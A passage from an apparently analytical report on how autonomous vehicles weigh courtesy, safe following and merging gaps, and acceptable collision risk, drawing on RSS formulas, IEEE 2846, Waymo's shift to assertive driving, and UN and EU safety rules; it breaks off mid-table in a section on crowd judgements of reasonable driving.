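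It is less useful for choosing λ_c. Including courtesy cut the inferred weight on keeping to the speed limit from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on avoiding jerk from 580 to 67,000. The inferred courtesy weight of 98,900 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other weights. Sun and colleagues say the right weight is difficult to set, and copying human drivers may not give the behaviour we want from a car. They suggest designers might make cars more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board.

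*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measures courtesy by how much a car changes what another driver is likely to do. In simulated encounters at a roundabout, a car optimised only for courtesy kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car, and the encounter took 4.4 seconds. A car optimised only for its own benefit kept 8.7 metres away and the encounter took 4.6 seconds, so in this case courtesy didn't slow traffic down. But the simulation gave the other car exact information about what the courteous car would do, which real drivers don't have.

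This measure can also count fast driving as courtesy. In one recorded encounter, a driver entering the roundabout braked almost to a stop while the driver already inside sped through. The method classed both as courteous, since neither got in the other's way. The driver inside may have been clearing the road for the other driver or may have been in a hurry.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) treats consideration for others as a set of limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules. These include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and not taking right of way that others have not given.

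Under the rule about hitting someone from behind, the starting gap is safe if the rear car stops short of the front car even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as we can reasonably expect. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up until its driver or computer responds, then brakes to a stop.

Let v be the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the rear car's response time and a its highest acceleration during that time. Let b be the braking we can count on from the rear car and B the hardest braking we expect from the front car, with b less than B.

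- While responding, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- While braking, it travels another (v + aρ)² / (2b).
- The front car travels u² / (2B) before it stops.

The safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if the result is negative:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B))

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.4 m while responding and reaches 21.5 m/s. The front car needs 25 m to stop. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 38.5 m and the safe gap is 23.9 m, so changing the judgement about what braking is reasonable nearly halves the gap.

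The other assumptions matter too:

| Assumptions | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48.2 m | 28.9 m |
| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 | 62.6 m | 40.6 m |
| Rear car does not speed up while responding | 35.0 m | 18.3 m |

Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must finish responding within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold. A car can apply the rule separately to each vehicle around it and obey the strictest result.

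The guarantee no longer holds if one of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 23.9 m because its designers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². In the formula's worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h.

The choice of b also affects passengers. If designers promised that the car would never brake harder than a comfort limit of 2 m/s², the safe gap would be about 101 m.

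### Room to merge

A merging car needs a safe gap to the car in front, and the driver behind needs a safe gap to the merging car. If all three vehicles travel at 20 m/s and the merging car is 4.5 m long, the opening must be about 91 m when b is 4 m/s² and 52 m when b is 6 m/s². A 60 m opening, or three seconds at that speed, is enough only when b is 6 m/s².

Even that may be optimistic, because the driver behind is probably human. If we allow that driver a second to respond and keep b at 6 m/s², the opening must be 69 m. In heavy traffic, where openings may be 30 or 40 m, the car could not merge under any of these assumptions unless someone made room for it.

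Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a rule can be too considerate, and reject one that would let a car change lanes only where it disturbs no one, because in most societies such a car would block traffic. A planner using Sun and colleagues' formula would behave in much the same way if λ_c were very large and the alternative were an empty road. The same trade-off applies to B, since an infinite B would require a car to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set reasonable values for the parameters, which could differ for human drivers, automated cars and icy roads.

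### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

IEEE 2846, published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, is the standard that comes closest to settling these assumptions. It lists what developers must make assumptions about when they model the behaviour of other road users. For example, according to slides on the final draft (IEEE, 2022), developers must assume a maximum braking rate for a vehicle their car is following. If there is also a vehicle behind, they must assume a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a maximum response time for it.

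These are the same four quantities as B, a, b and ρ in the RSS formula, but the standard gives them symbols instead of values. It also sets no pass or fail criteria for particular situations. A developer who assumes braking at 4 m/s² and one who assumes 6 m/s² could both comply. The standard requires assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This leaves open how rare a behaviour must be before a developer can ignore it.

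The working group also reviewed 30 documents for measurements of how road users move. The pedestrian speeds it found ranged from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. A car programmed to assume that every pedestrian might run at 12.4 m/s could hardly drive in a city, but assuming a lower top speed means accepting some risk of colliding with the fastest runners.

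The slides report only two such assumptions in existing regulation. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treated braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

IEEE has since extended the standard but has not set the values. It lists the 2022 version as active, and an amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reports that the approved draft was on sale in May 2026, with formal publication due that summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways for developers to find values for their own situations. The original standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE says that complying with it does not guarantee safety.

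### Can recorded driving supply the numbers?

If regulators don't set the values, developers can try to infer them from how people drive. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the IEEE method to extract limits on other road users' behaviour from driving data. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes an RSS-based planner, cites a study that calibrated the RSS following rule on recordings of everyday driving.

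*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from each vehicle's recent movements. The paper argues against fixed thresholds because braking depends on the weather, the vehicle and the driver's style. It still fixes some values, including a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways, which would lengthen the gap in the worked example from 23.9 m to 33.8 m.

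RSS can be fitted to the gaps that people leave, but the fitted values are hard to interpret. With the same speeds, ρ, a and B as before, drivers who keep a gap of two seconds, or 40 m, fit the formula if b is 4.2 m/s², and drivers who keep a gap of one second fit it if b is 6.7 m/s². The second group may reliably brake harder, but they may instead be inattentive or willing to accept more risk. The gap alone also can't identify the parameters, since 40 m also fits braking at 6 m/s² with a response time of about one second. To separate these explanations, researchers need recordings of how drivers respond and brake in emergencies.

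Customs may also differ by place. Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the time drivers entering a roundabout acted mainly out of courtesy, self-interest or "confidence", which here means a preference for making the other driver's response predictable.

| Roundabout | Signs at entrances | Pairs of cars | Courtesy | Self-interest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stop | 168 | 49% | 27% | 23% |
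| United States | Yield | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany | Yield | 26 | 14% | 35% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the American and German roundabouts with yield signs to culture. The evidence is weak, because they compared one such site in each country, with about 25 pairs of cars at each. The two American sites differ from each other slightly more than the American site with yield signs differs from the German one, so the kind of sign, the layout or the amount of traffic could matter as much as the country. Whichever explanation is right, a courtesy weight that a designer fits at one roundabout may be wrong at the next.

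### Waymo's more assertive cars

The robotaxi company Waymo has changed how much priority its cars give others. *Your Waymo May Be Driving More Like a Human* (SFist, June 2025) summarised a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told the *Chronicle* that an assertive driver is more predictable to other people. Margines also said that the company's data showed the change had made the cars safer.

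In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), another product director, Chris Ludwick, said Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy streets and said overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they also should not obstruct traffic, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck as a human would.

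Riders and other road users had complained about the old style. One San Francisco passenger avoided Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds them at least as agile as Uber drivers, though they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars. A pedestrian preferred the old style. A Waymo had begun to accelerate as soon as he passed the front of it, while he was still in the crosswalk. Another resident dislikes waiting behind a car that stops fully on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when a rolling stop is safe. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

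Local custom explains some of the pressure to change. In WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley told NPR that when two cars reach a four-way stop together in San Francisco, the more assertive driver usually goes first. Waymos used to give way every time. Always yielding is pleasant for the other driver, but it may delay everyone behind the Waymo.

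Complaints of both kinds continued in 2026. A CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as Waymos that got in the way of emergency services (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, Waymos blocked junctions and left some people stuck for more than three hours (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). Officials in Texas documented at least 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, after California had banned the cars from its freeways over a string of incidents, Waymo issued another recall. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, links that recall to closed freeway lanes and junctions where police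 direct traffic.

A car may pass a school bus because it failed to recognise the stop signal, or block a junction because its software cannot interpret the situation, so assertive programming should not be blamed for all of this.

Crash statistics do not suggest the new style has made the cars dangerous overall. Waymo estimates that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. But these figures combine driving from before and after the change, so they cannot show its effect. They also leave out most of what people complain about, such as pedestrians hurrying out of a crosswalk.

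### A limit or a price

A designer can treat courtesy as a limit, for example by requiring that the car never make another driver brake harder than 1 m/s². Wongpiromsarn's highway-merging test similarly used a threshold for the braking of the car behind. Alternatively, the designer can weigh the burden on other drivers against the car's other goals, as Sun and colleagues do, and let the car impose that burden when those goals matter enough.

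As with braking, the argument for using a penalty instead of a hard limit is that circumstances vary. Suppose a car can merge now and delay one driver by 2 seconds, or wait 10 seconds for a clear opening, and that its planner weights other people's delay ten times as heavily as its own. With nobody behind the car, merging has a penalty of 20 and waiting has a penalty of 10, so it waits. With five cars queuing behind it, the penalty for waiting rises to 10 + 10 × 50 = 510, so it merges. If merging would make the other driver brake at 1.5 m/s², a hard limit of 1 m/s² would keep the car waiting however long the queue grew.

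But with enough cars in the queue, the same arithmetic would justify frightening a pedestrian to save everyone else a few seconds. The people in the crosswalk also have no say in setting λ_c. A robotaxi company earns its money from its passengers, who benefit from a low λ_c, and not from pedestrians. A published limit would at least let other road users know what to expect.

A limit can vary with the situation. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used driving data to learn how drivers share responsibility for avoiding collisions in different situations. They built those shares into a safety constraint, so the car can plan for some cooperation from others instead of the worst case. This makes the limit more flexible, but it also builds in existing driving customs, including bad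 ones.

The two approaches can also be combined. RSS limits only what could cause a collision and lets the planner weigh other goals within those limits. The most defensible division is probably to set limits on burdens that endanger or frighten people and to weigh delay against other goals, since people on busy roads constantly delay one another.

Recorded merges could show which approach better describes human drivers. If merging drivers treat courtesy as a limit, they should rarely make the driver behind brake harder than a certain rate, however long they have waited. If they treat it as a cost, the braking they impose should rise gradually with the wait. Sun and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two because it compared a courtesy cost with no courtesy.

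Such data would still describe only the people who impose the burden. Researchers should also ask those who bear it, by having an automated car cut in front of drivers on a test track at different distances. They could tell the drivers that the car was empty, carrying a passenger, or had ten vehicles stuck behind it. If the smallest gap drivers accepted was the same each time, that would support a fixed limit, but if they accepted a smaller gap when more people benefited, that would support weighing the burden against the benefit.

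Waymo could test its settings on real streets by comparing the same junctions before and after a software update, recording how hard following drivers brake, how often pedestrians hurry or step back, and how long queues last. If queues shortened while the other two measures stayed the same, the old settings were more cautious than necessary. If all three changed, Waymo could calculate how many seconds of queuing the update had saved for each additional pedestrian who had to step back.

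## How much collision risk is acceptable?

Hard braking and pushy merging are unpleasant, but a collision can kill someone. Since driving always carries some risk, anyone who allows automated cars on the road accepts some deaths, even if they never say how many. Regulators and researchers have tried to find an acceptable number using three benchmarks: the performance of a good human driver, the death rate on today's roads, and the risks people accept in other parts of life.

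### As good as a careful driver

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (ADSs), which do all the driving while they are switched on. One text, numbered 185 by the UN commission that hosts the forum (UNECE, 2026), sets the conditions for approving vehicles. The other is a Global Technical Regulation. Countries that use it, including the United States, must still write it into their own rules or explain why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency.

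UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the standard requires an ADS to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft described this driver as "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

A manufacturer shows that it meets the standard mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) says the manufacturer must also provide a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring once the cars are in use. According to the minutes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

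This approach makes sense because no list of tests could cover everything that happens on a road, and a manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can design for them. But "competent and careful" is as vague as "comfortable", so two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of a framework that will need refinement.

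The UN's standard compares an ADS with a careful driver, not an average one. Suppose drivers on average cause 10 deaths per 100 million hours of driving, and careful drivers cause 6. An ADS that causes 8 is safer than the average driver but fails the standard. The average rate is easy to estimate from accident statistics, but the rate for careful drivers is hard to estimate because the statistics include drunk and distracted drivers and seldom show how much careful drivers drove.

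### A driver made of formulas

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. If a modelled driver would have avoided a crash in a given situation, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated driving system should avoid it too.

In one model, the driver notices that a vehicle in the next lane is cutting in once it strays more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away, reaching 7.6 m/s². The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both vehicles are going and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent.

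Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*. In each near-crash, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The recordings came from a study of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The researchers reconstructed the events in simulation and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

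| Compared with the human driver, the model | Fixed reaction time | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

The model with the fixed reaction time typically braked half a second later than the real driver. Its delay is 1.15 seconds however fast the other vehicle moves sideways. A vehicle drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s covers less than 60 cm in that time, but one moving at 2 m/s covers 2.3 m and is already in the way. In all three crashes, the other vehicle moved sideways relatively fast.

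The Fuzzy Safety Model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human driver, and in five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier. It once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues consider it too careful, because it could label a crash preventable when no human driver could have prevented it.

The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a driver who reacted too late would have crashed and so would not appear among the near-crashes. This bias is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. The researchers left out events where distraction played a part, but the volunteers were ordinary drivers who were not selected for skill. A model of a *competent and careful* driver should therefore do at least as well as they did.

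The test covered only drivers who responded to a cut-in by braking. It still shows that the benchmark remains vague even when it is written as formulas. In three of these events, a crash by an ADS would be excusable under one model but not the other, although both models appear in the same regulation.

### One death in ten million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles and robotaxis in predefined areas. A footnote suggests that a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could be acceptable when these vehicles enter the market. The figure comes from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

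A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour means one death in more than 1,100 years of non-stop driving for a single vehicle, but about 37 deaths a year for a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day.

The footnote is only a suggestion. The manufacturer defines its own criterion and may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It mainly added requirements for automated valet parking, where cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid *all* collisions with anyone or anything crossing their path. This absolute rule is realistic at parking speeds, but it would keep a car off most roads.

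*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's research centre, stresses that 10⁻⁷ is one example. A manufacturer could instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or injuries or collisions. The manufacturer should compare a robotaxi with taxis and an automated truck with trucks.

The choice of unit can change which vehicles pass. Under a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle that averages 15 km/h is allowed 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres, while a truck that averages 80 km/h is allowed only 1.25. The shuttle is therefore allowed more than five times as many deaths over the same distance, even though deaths should be easier to avoid at lower speeds.

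Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that accident data mix careful drivers with everyone else, and suggest that manufacturers could compensate by setting a more ambitious target. In its comments on a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should only have to show that they meet them. ETSC has a point, because a company that chooses its own criterion has an incentive to choose one it can pass. The best reply is that a regulator may know too little about a new kind of service to pick a sensible figure, but that argument weakens as fleets spend more time on the road.

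A rate this low is as hard to check as a δ of one in ten million. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years, and after every major software update, the earlier hours might no longer count.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe ways around this. A manufacturer can simulate many dangerous situations and weight each by how often it occurs on real roads, or replay recorded trips with the new software. It can also treat a rare failure as a combination of more common ones and test each separately. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once an hour, and its camera and radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million hours, and engineers can confirm the two individual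 rates with far less driving. But if heavy snow hides even one pedestrian in a million from both sensors, they both miss about a hundred times as often.

### From an hour to a single decision

A planner chooses a trajectory rather than a death rate, typically about ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Dividing 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equally among these decisions gives about 3 × 10⁻¹² deaths per decision, or one death in 360 billion decisions.

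Researchers who plan with chance constraints often set the tolerated collision probability δ at 0.01 or 0.001. If a car made ten decisions a second and each carried a separate 1% chance of a collision, it would crash 360 times an hour. Research planners crash far less often than that because δ doesn't measure the separate chance of a collision at each decision.

A collision-risk threshold usually limits the probability of a collision, or of coming too close. Coming too close usually doesn't lead to contact, and most collisions aren't fatal.

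The decisions also overlap. If each plan covers the next five seconds, about fifty successive plans include the moment when the car passes a particular pedestrian. Adding up the risks of these plans would count a single stumble by that pedestrian about fifty times. Adding up the risks of the steps within one plan can also count it more than once.

Replanning makes the largest difference. A typical planner calculates the risk of a trajectory as if the car were going to follow it to the end, but the car makes a new plan a tenth of a second later. If the pedestrian has started to drift into the road by then, the car can brake, so much of the risk calculated for the original plan never materializes.

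Finally, δ is a ceiling that matters only in tight situations, whereas an hourly rate averages over everything, including empty roads.

To connect the two numbers, a designer would have to estimate each of these effects. Suppose a car has two tight encounters an hour, and in each its first plan uses the full δ of 0.01. Later plans prevent all but one in 1,000 of the resulting breaches, one in ten of the remaining breaches becomes a collision, and one collision in fifty is fatal. The death rate is then:

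2 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is well below 10⁻⁷. If later plans let through one breach in 100 instead, the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the limit, with the same δ. Simulating whole drives and adjusting δ until the death rate is acceptable would be more sensible than calculating δ from the hourly figure. The simulation must also allow for errors in the planner's risk estimates. In the corridor test by Serfling and colleagues, the robot came within collision distance about fifty times as often as its planner predicted.

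### Borrowing a limit from other risks

A group at the Technical University of Munich has tried to give planners a limit they can apply directly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a road user as:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is estimated from American crash records, using speed, mass, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The estimate deliberately leaves out age, gender and other personal characteristics. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, so a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.02 has the same risk, 0.002, as a 0.2% chance of a collision with a harm of 1. Unlike a chance constraint on collisions, this measure treats a bump and a fatal impact differently.

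The risk changes along a trajectory, and the planner uses the highest value for each road user. This avoids counting the same possible collision many times, but it can underestimate the total risk. If a cyclist might swerve at either of two moments, the chance of a collision overall is higher than the chance at the riskier moment alone.

The planner then sorts its candidate trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest non-empty level. A trajectory that exceeds the *maximum acceptable risk* cannot be in the top level. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, for example, the car stays behind. Within the top level, the planner weighs risk against comfort and travel time. If that level is empty, it considers only risk until a valid trajectory becomes available again.

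This approach combines methods described earlier by ranking levels, setting a hard limit between them and using weights within each level. It always produces a plan, but as with other hard limits, the car's priorities can change abruptly. If the risk of the safest trajectory rises from just under the limit to just over it, saving time no longer counts at all.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave no value for the maximum acceptable risk and left it to social consensus. They point out that society already implicitly weighs risk against the flow of traffic when it sets urban speed limits.

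A follow-up from the same university, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), made a first attempt to quantify an accepted risk. It compared automated cars with other means of transport and considered how ethical and psychological factors affect whether people accept them. It modeled this approach on the approval of medicines, where regulators weigh risks against benefits. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower thresholds led to lower risks. This shows that the threshold works in the planner, but not which threshold is right.

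The comparison with other transport is attractive because it uses what people do instead of what they say, but it is hard to interpret. Motorcyclists accept far more risk than train passengers, so the answer depends heavily on which group a researcher picks. People may also put up with a risk because they have no alternative, like someone who drives to work because there is no bus.

The analogy with medicines is also weak because a patient bears most of a drug's risks, receives most of its benefits and can usually refuse it, whereas a pedestrian who meets a robotaxi gets little from the ride and never agreed to it. The risks people take for their own benefit are therefore poor evidence of how much risk others may impose on them. A better comparison would be with risks people bear for others' benefit, such as the risk existing traffic poses to pedestrians, but that comparison again depends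 on accident statistics.

### How much safer than people?

Automated vehicles that are only as safe as human drivers may not satisfy the public. Geisslinger and colleagues expect wide acceptance to require significantly greater safety, and cite a 2021 paper by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan on the psychology behind "extreme safety demands for self-driving cars". Ciuffo and colleagues likewise allow manufacturers to account for society's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles.

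Some of this demand is reasonable. A sober, attentive driver is safer than average, so a car that only matches the average would increase that driver's risk. People may also want a margin for error because they doubt the manufacturer's estimates.

A large safety margin has drawbacks, however. If the public insisted on cars five times as safe as the EU's figure, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and a fleet would need about 150 million hours without a death to show that it met this limit. Delay could also lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per 100 million hours and an ADS causes 7. Replacing 100 million hours of human driving with the ADS would save three lives, and a rule that kept it off the road until it caused only 2 deaths would allow those three deaths in the meantime. But a few shocking crashes could turn people against the technology and delay it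 further, and death rates alone can't tell us how large that effect would be.

Few people know how dangerous driving is now, so a survey that asks only "How much safer should these cars be?" would be a poor way to set the limit. It would be better to show people the current death rate and a proposed rate for automated cars, then ask whether regulators should allow the cars. Researchers could randomly vary the proposed rate, whether respondents imagine themselves as passengers or pedestrians, and whether they learn how many deaths a delay would cause. Regulators would have good reason to take the acceptable rate seriously if it barely changed with the description. If it changed several-fold, the survey would mainly have measured the effect of the wording.

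### Who bears the risk

All three approaches can obscure how risk is distributed by averaging it. Suppose that, per 100 million hours, human-driven cars kill five of their occupants and five pedestrians. An ADS that kills one occupant and eight pedestrians lowers the total from ten to nine, so its overall risk isn't unreasonable under the EU's definition. But pedestrians, who didn't choose the car, are 60% more likely to die.

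Such a shift could easily happen. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck protects the car's passengers but endangers the cyclist. Geisslinger also cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimize everyone's total risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. This preference gives manufacturers a reason to sell cars that favor their passengers.

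A cyclist is far more vulnerable in a collision than the people in a car. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. By the formula in the Munich planner, the impact changes the cyclist's speed by 8.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. A car programmed to protect only its passengers would therefore give little weight to avoiding this collision.

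A defender of the average could reply that it saves the most lives, and that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so their gains and losses roughly cancel out. This is a fair argument for people who are both, but the gains and losses don't cancel out for children, people who can't afford robotaxis, or those who walk or cycle everywhere.

Regulators could instead set a separate limit for each group, so that no group is worse off than with human drivers. In the example, the limit for pedestrians would be five deaths per 100 million hours, and the ADS would fail. But confirming that lower rate would take about 60 million hours without a pedestrian death, instead of 30 million hours without any death. Limits for narrower groups, such as cyclists at night, would take even longer to verify, so regulators would have to decide which groups get their own limit.

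The EU regulation already departs from a pure average. It forbids an ADS to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. Its rules for collisions with road users who suddenly enter the lane also depend on who is at risk. If another vehicle cuts in and the gap is closing at 60 km/h, an ordinary ADS must avoid the collision if it is at least 1.64 seconds away. A shuttle with standing passengers must avoid it only if it is at least 3.63 seconds away, because the rules assume that the shuttle brakes at 2.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² to keep them from falling. If a pedestrian or cyclist enters the lane, the rules assume braking at 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing.

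Another reply is to make the planner itself account for who is at risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that a car's decisions must take into account the risk from each road user's perspective. The Munich planner takes a similar approach, with terms in its cost function for the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the greatest possible harm to anyone. A further term reduces the weight of risks that people are responsible for creating, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

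Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with a "selfish" one that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios, as many as in the later study, and left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly less risk than with the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar. The results for harm in the collisions that occurred were less conclusive. The two planners did similar harm to people outside the car, which the researchers attributed to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

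Their example settings, which weight the principles equally, can also make the planner select a plan that increases one person's risk and helps nobody. Suppose one plan exposes the passenger to a risk of 1 and a cyclist to a risk of 2, in some small unit, and another exposes both to 2. If the greatest possible harm is the same, the first plan scores 1.5 for average risk and 1 for inequality, a total of 2.5. The second scores 2 and 0, so the planner selects it, even though it doubles the passenger's risk. To prevent this, the weight on inequality must be less than half the weight on average risk. The designers of such a planner would do better to give extra weight to the people at greatest risk than to penalize inequality itself.

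### What would settle the choice

An ADS can meet the stated rate and still fail the human benchmark. Suppose it causes only two deaths per 100 million hours, far fewer than careful human drivers, but causes both in situations that any attentive person would have handled, such as a truck parked across the lane. It easily meets the EU's figure. Whether it drives at least as well as a competent and careful driver depends on whether we compare total deaths or individual situations, and the models in Regulation No. 157 compare situations.

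Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will prefer the rate, while someone who thinks each victim was entitled to ordinary care will also want the comparison by situation. Crash data can't show that either of them is wrong, but researchers could measure how often the two would disagree by replaying every serious crash involving an ADS with a model of a careful driver, as Olleja and colleagues did with near-crashes. They would first need a better model that can steer as well as brake and has been tested against real crashes as well as near-crashes. They should also replay crashes that human drivers caused, with the ADS driving instead.

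If the careful driver could have prevented hardly any of the ADS's crashes, the two standards would give the same results in practice, and regulators could use whichever is easier to check. If the driver could have prevented many of them, regulators would need both a rate for the fleet, broken down by who dies, and a duty to fix any failure that a careful driver would have avoided. The monitoring required by the new UN rules could supply the crash records if manufacturers report enough detail to reconstruct each crash and count the hours driven on each type of road.

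## Do people agree on where the line falls?

A limit on discomfort, discourtesy or risk would be easier to defend if most people agreed on roughly where to set it. Researchers have studied this agreement mainly by showing people two ways of driving through the same situation and asking which is better.

### 40,560 votes on simulated driving

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic situations and matched drives through the same situation to make 1,682 pairs. Sixty-five people watched videos of both drives in a pair and chose the more reasonable one, giving 40,560 judgements, or about 24 per pair. They were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had all reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs.

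The study measures agreement on a pair as:

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the two drives, so a is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. If 10 of 14 people choose the same drive, a is 6/14, or 0.43. The winning drive's share of the vote is (1 + a) / 2.

| Winner's share of the vote | Agreement a | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0 to 0.2 | 180 | 11% |
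| Over 60%, up to 70% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 146 | 9% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 325 | 19% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 0.6 to 0.8 | 268 | 16% |
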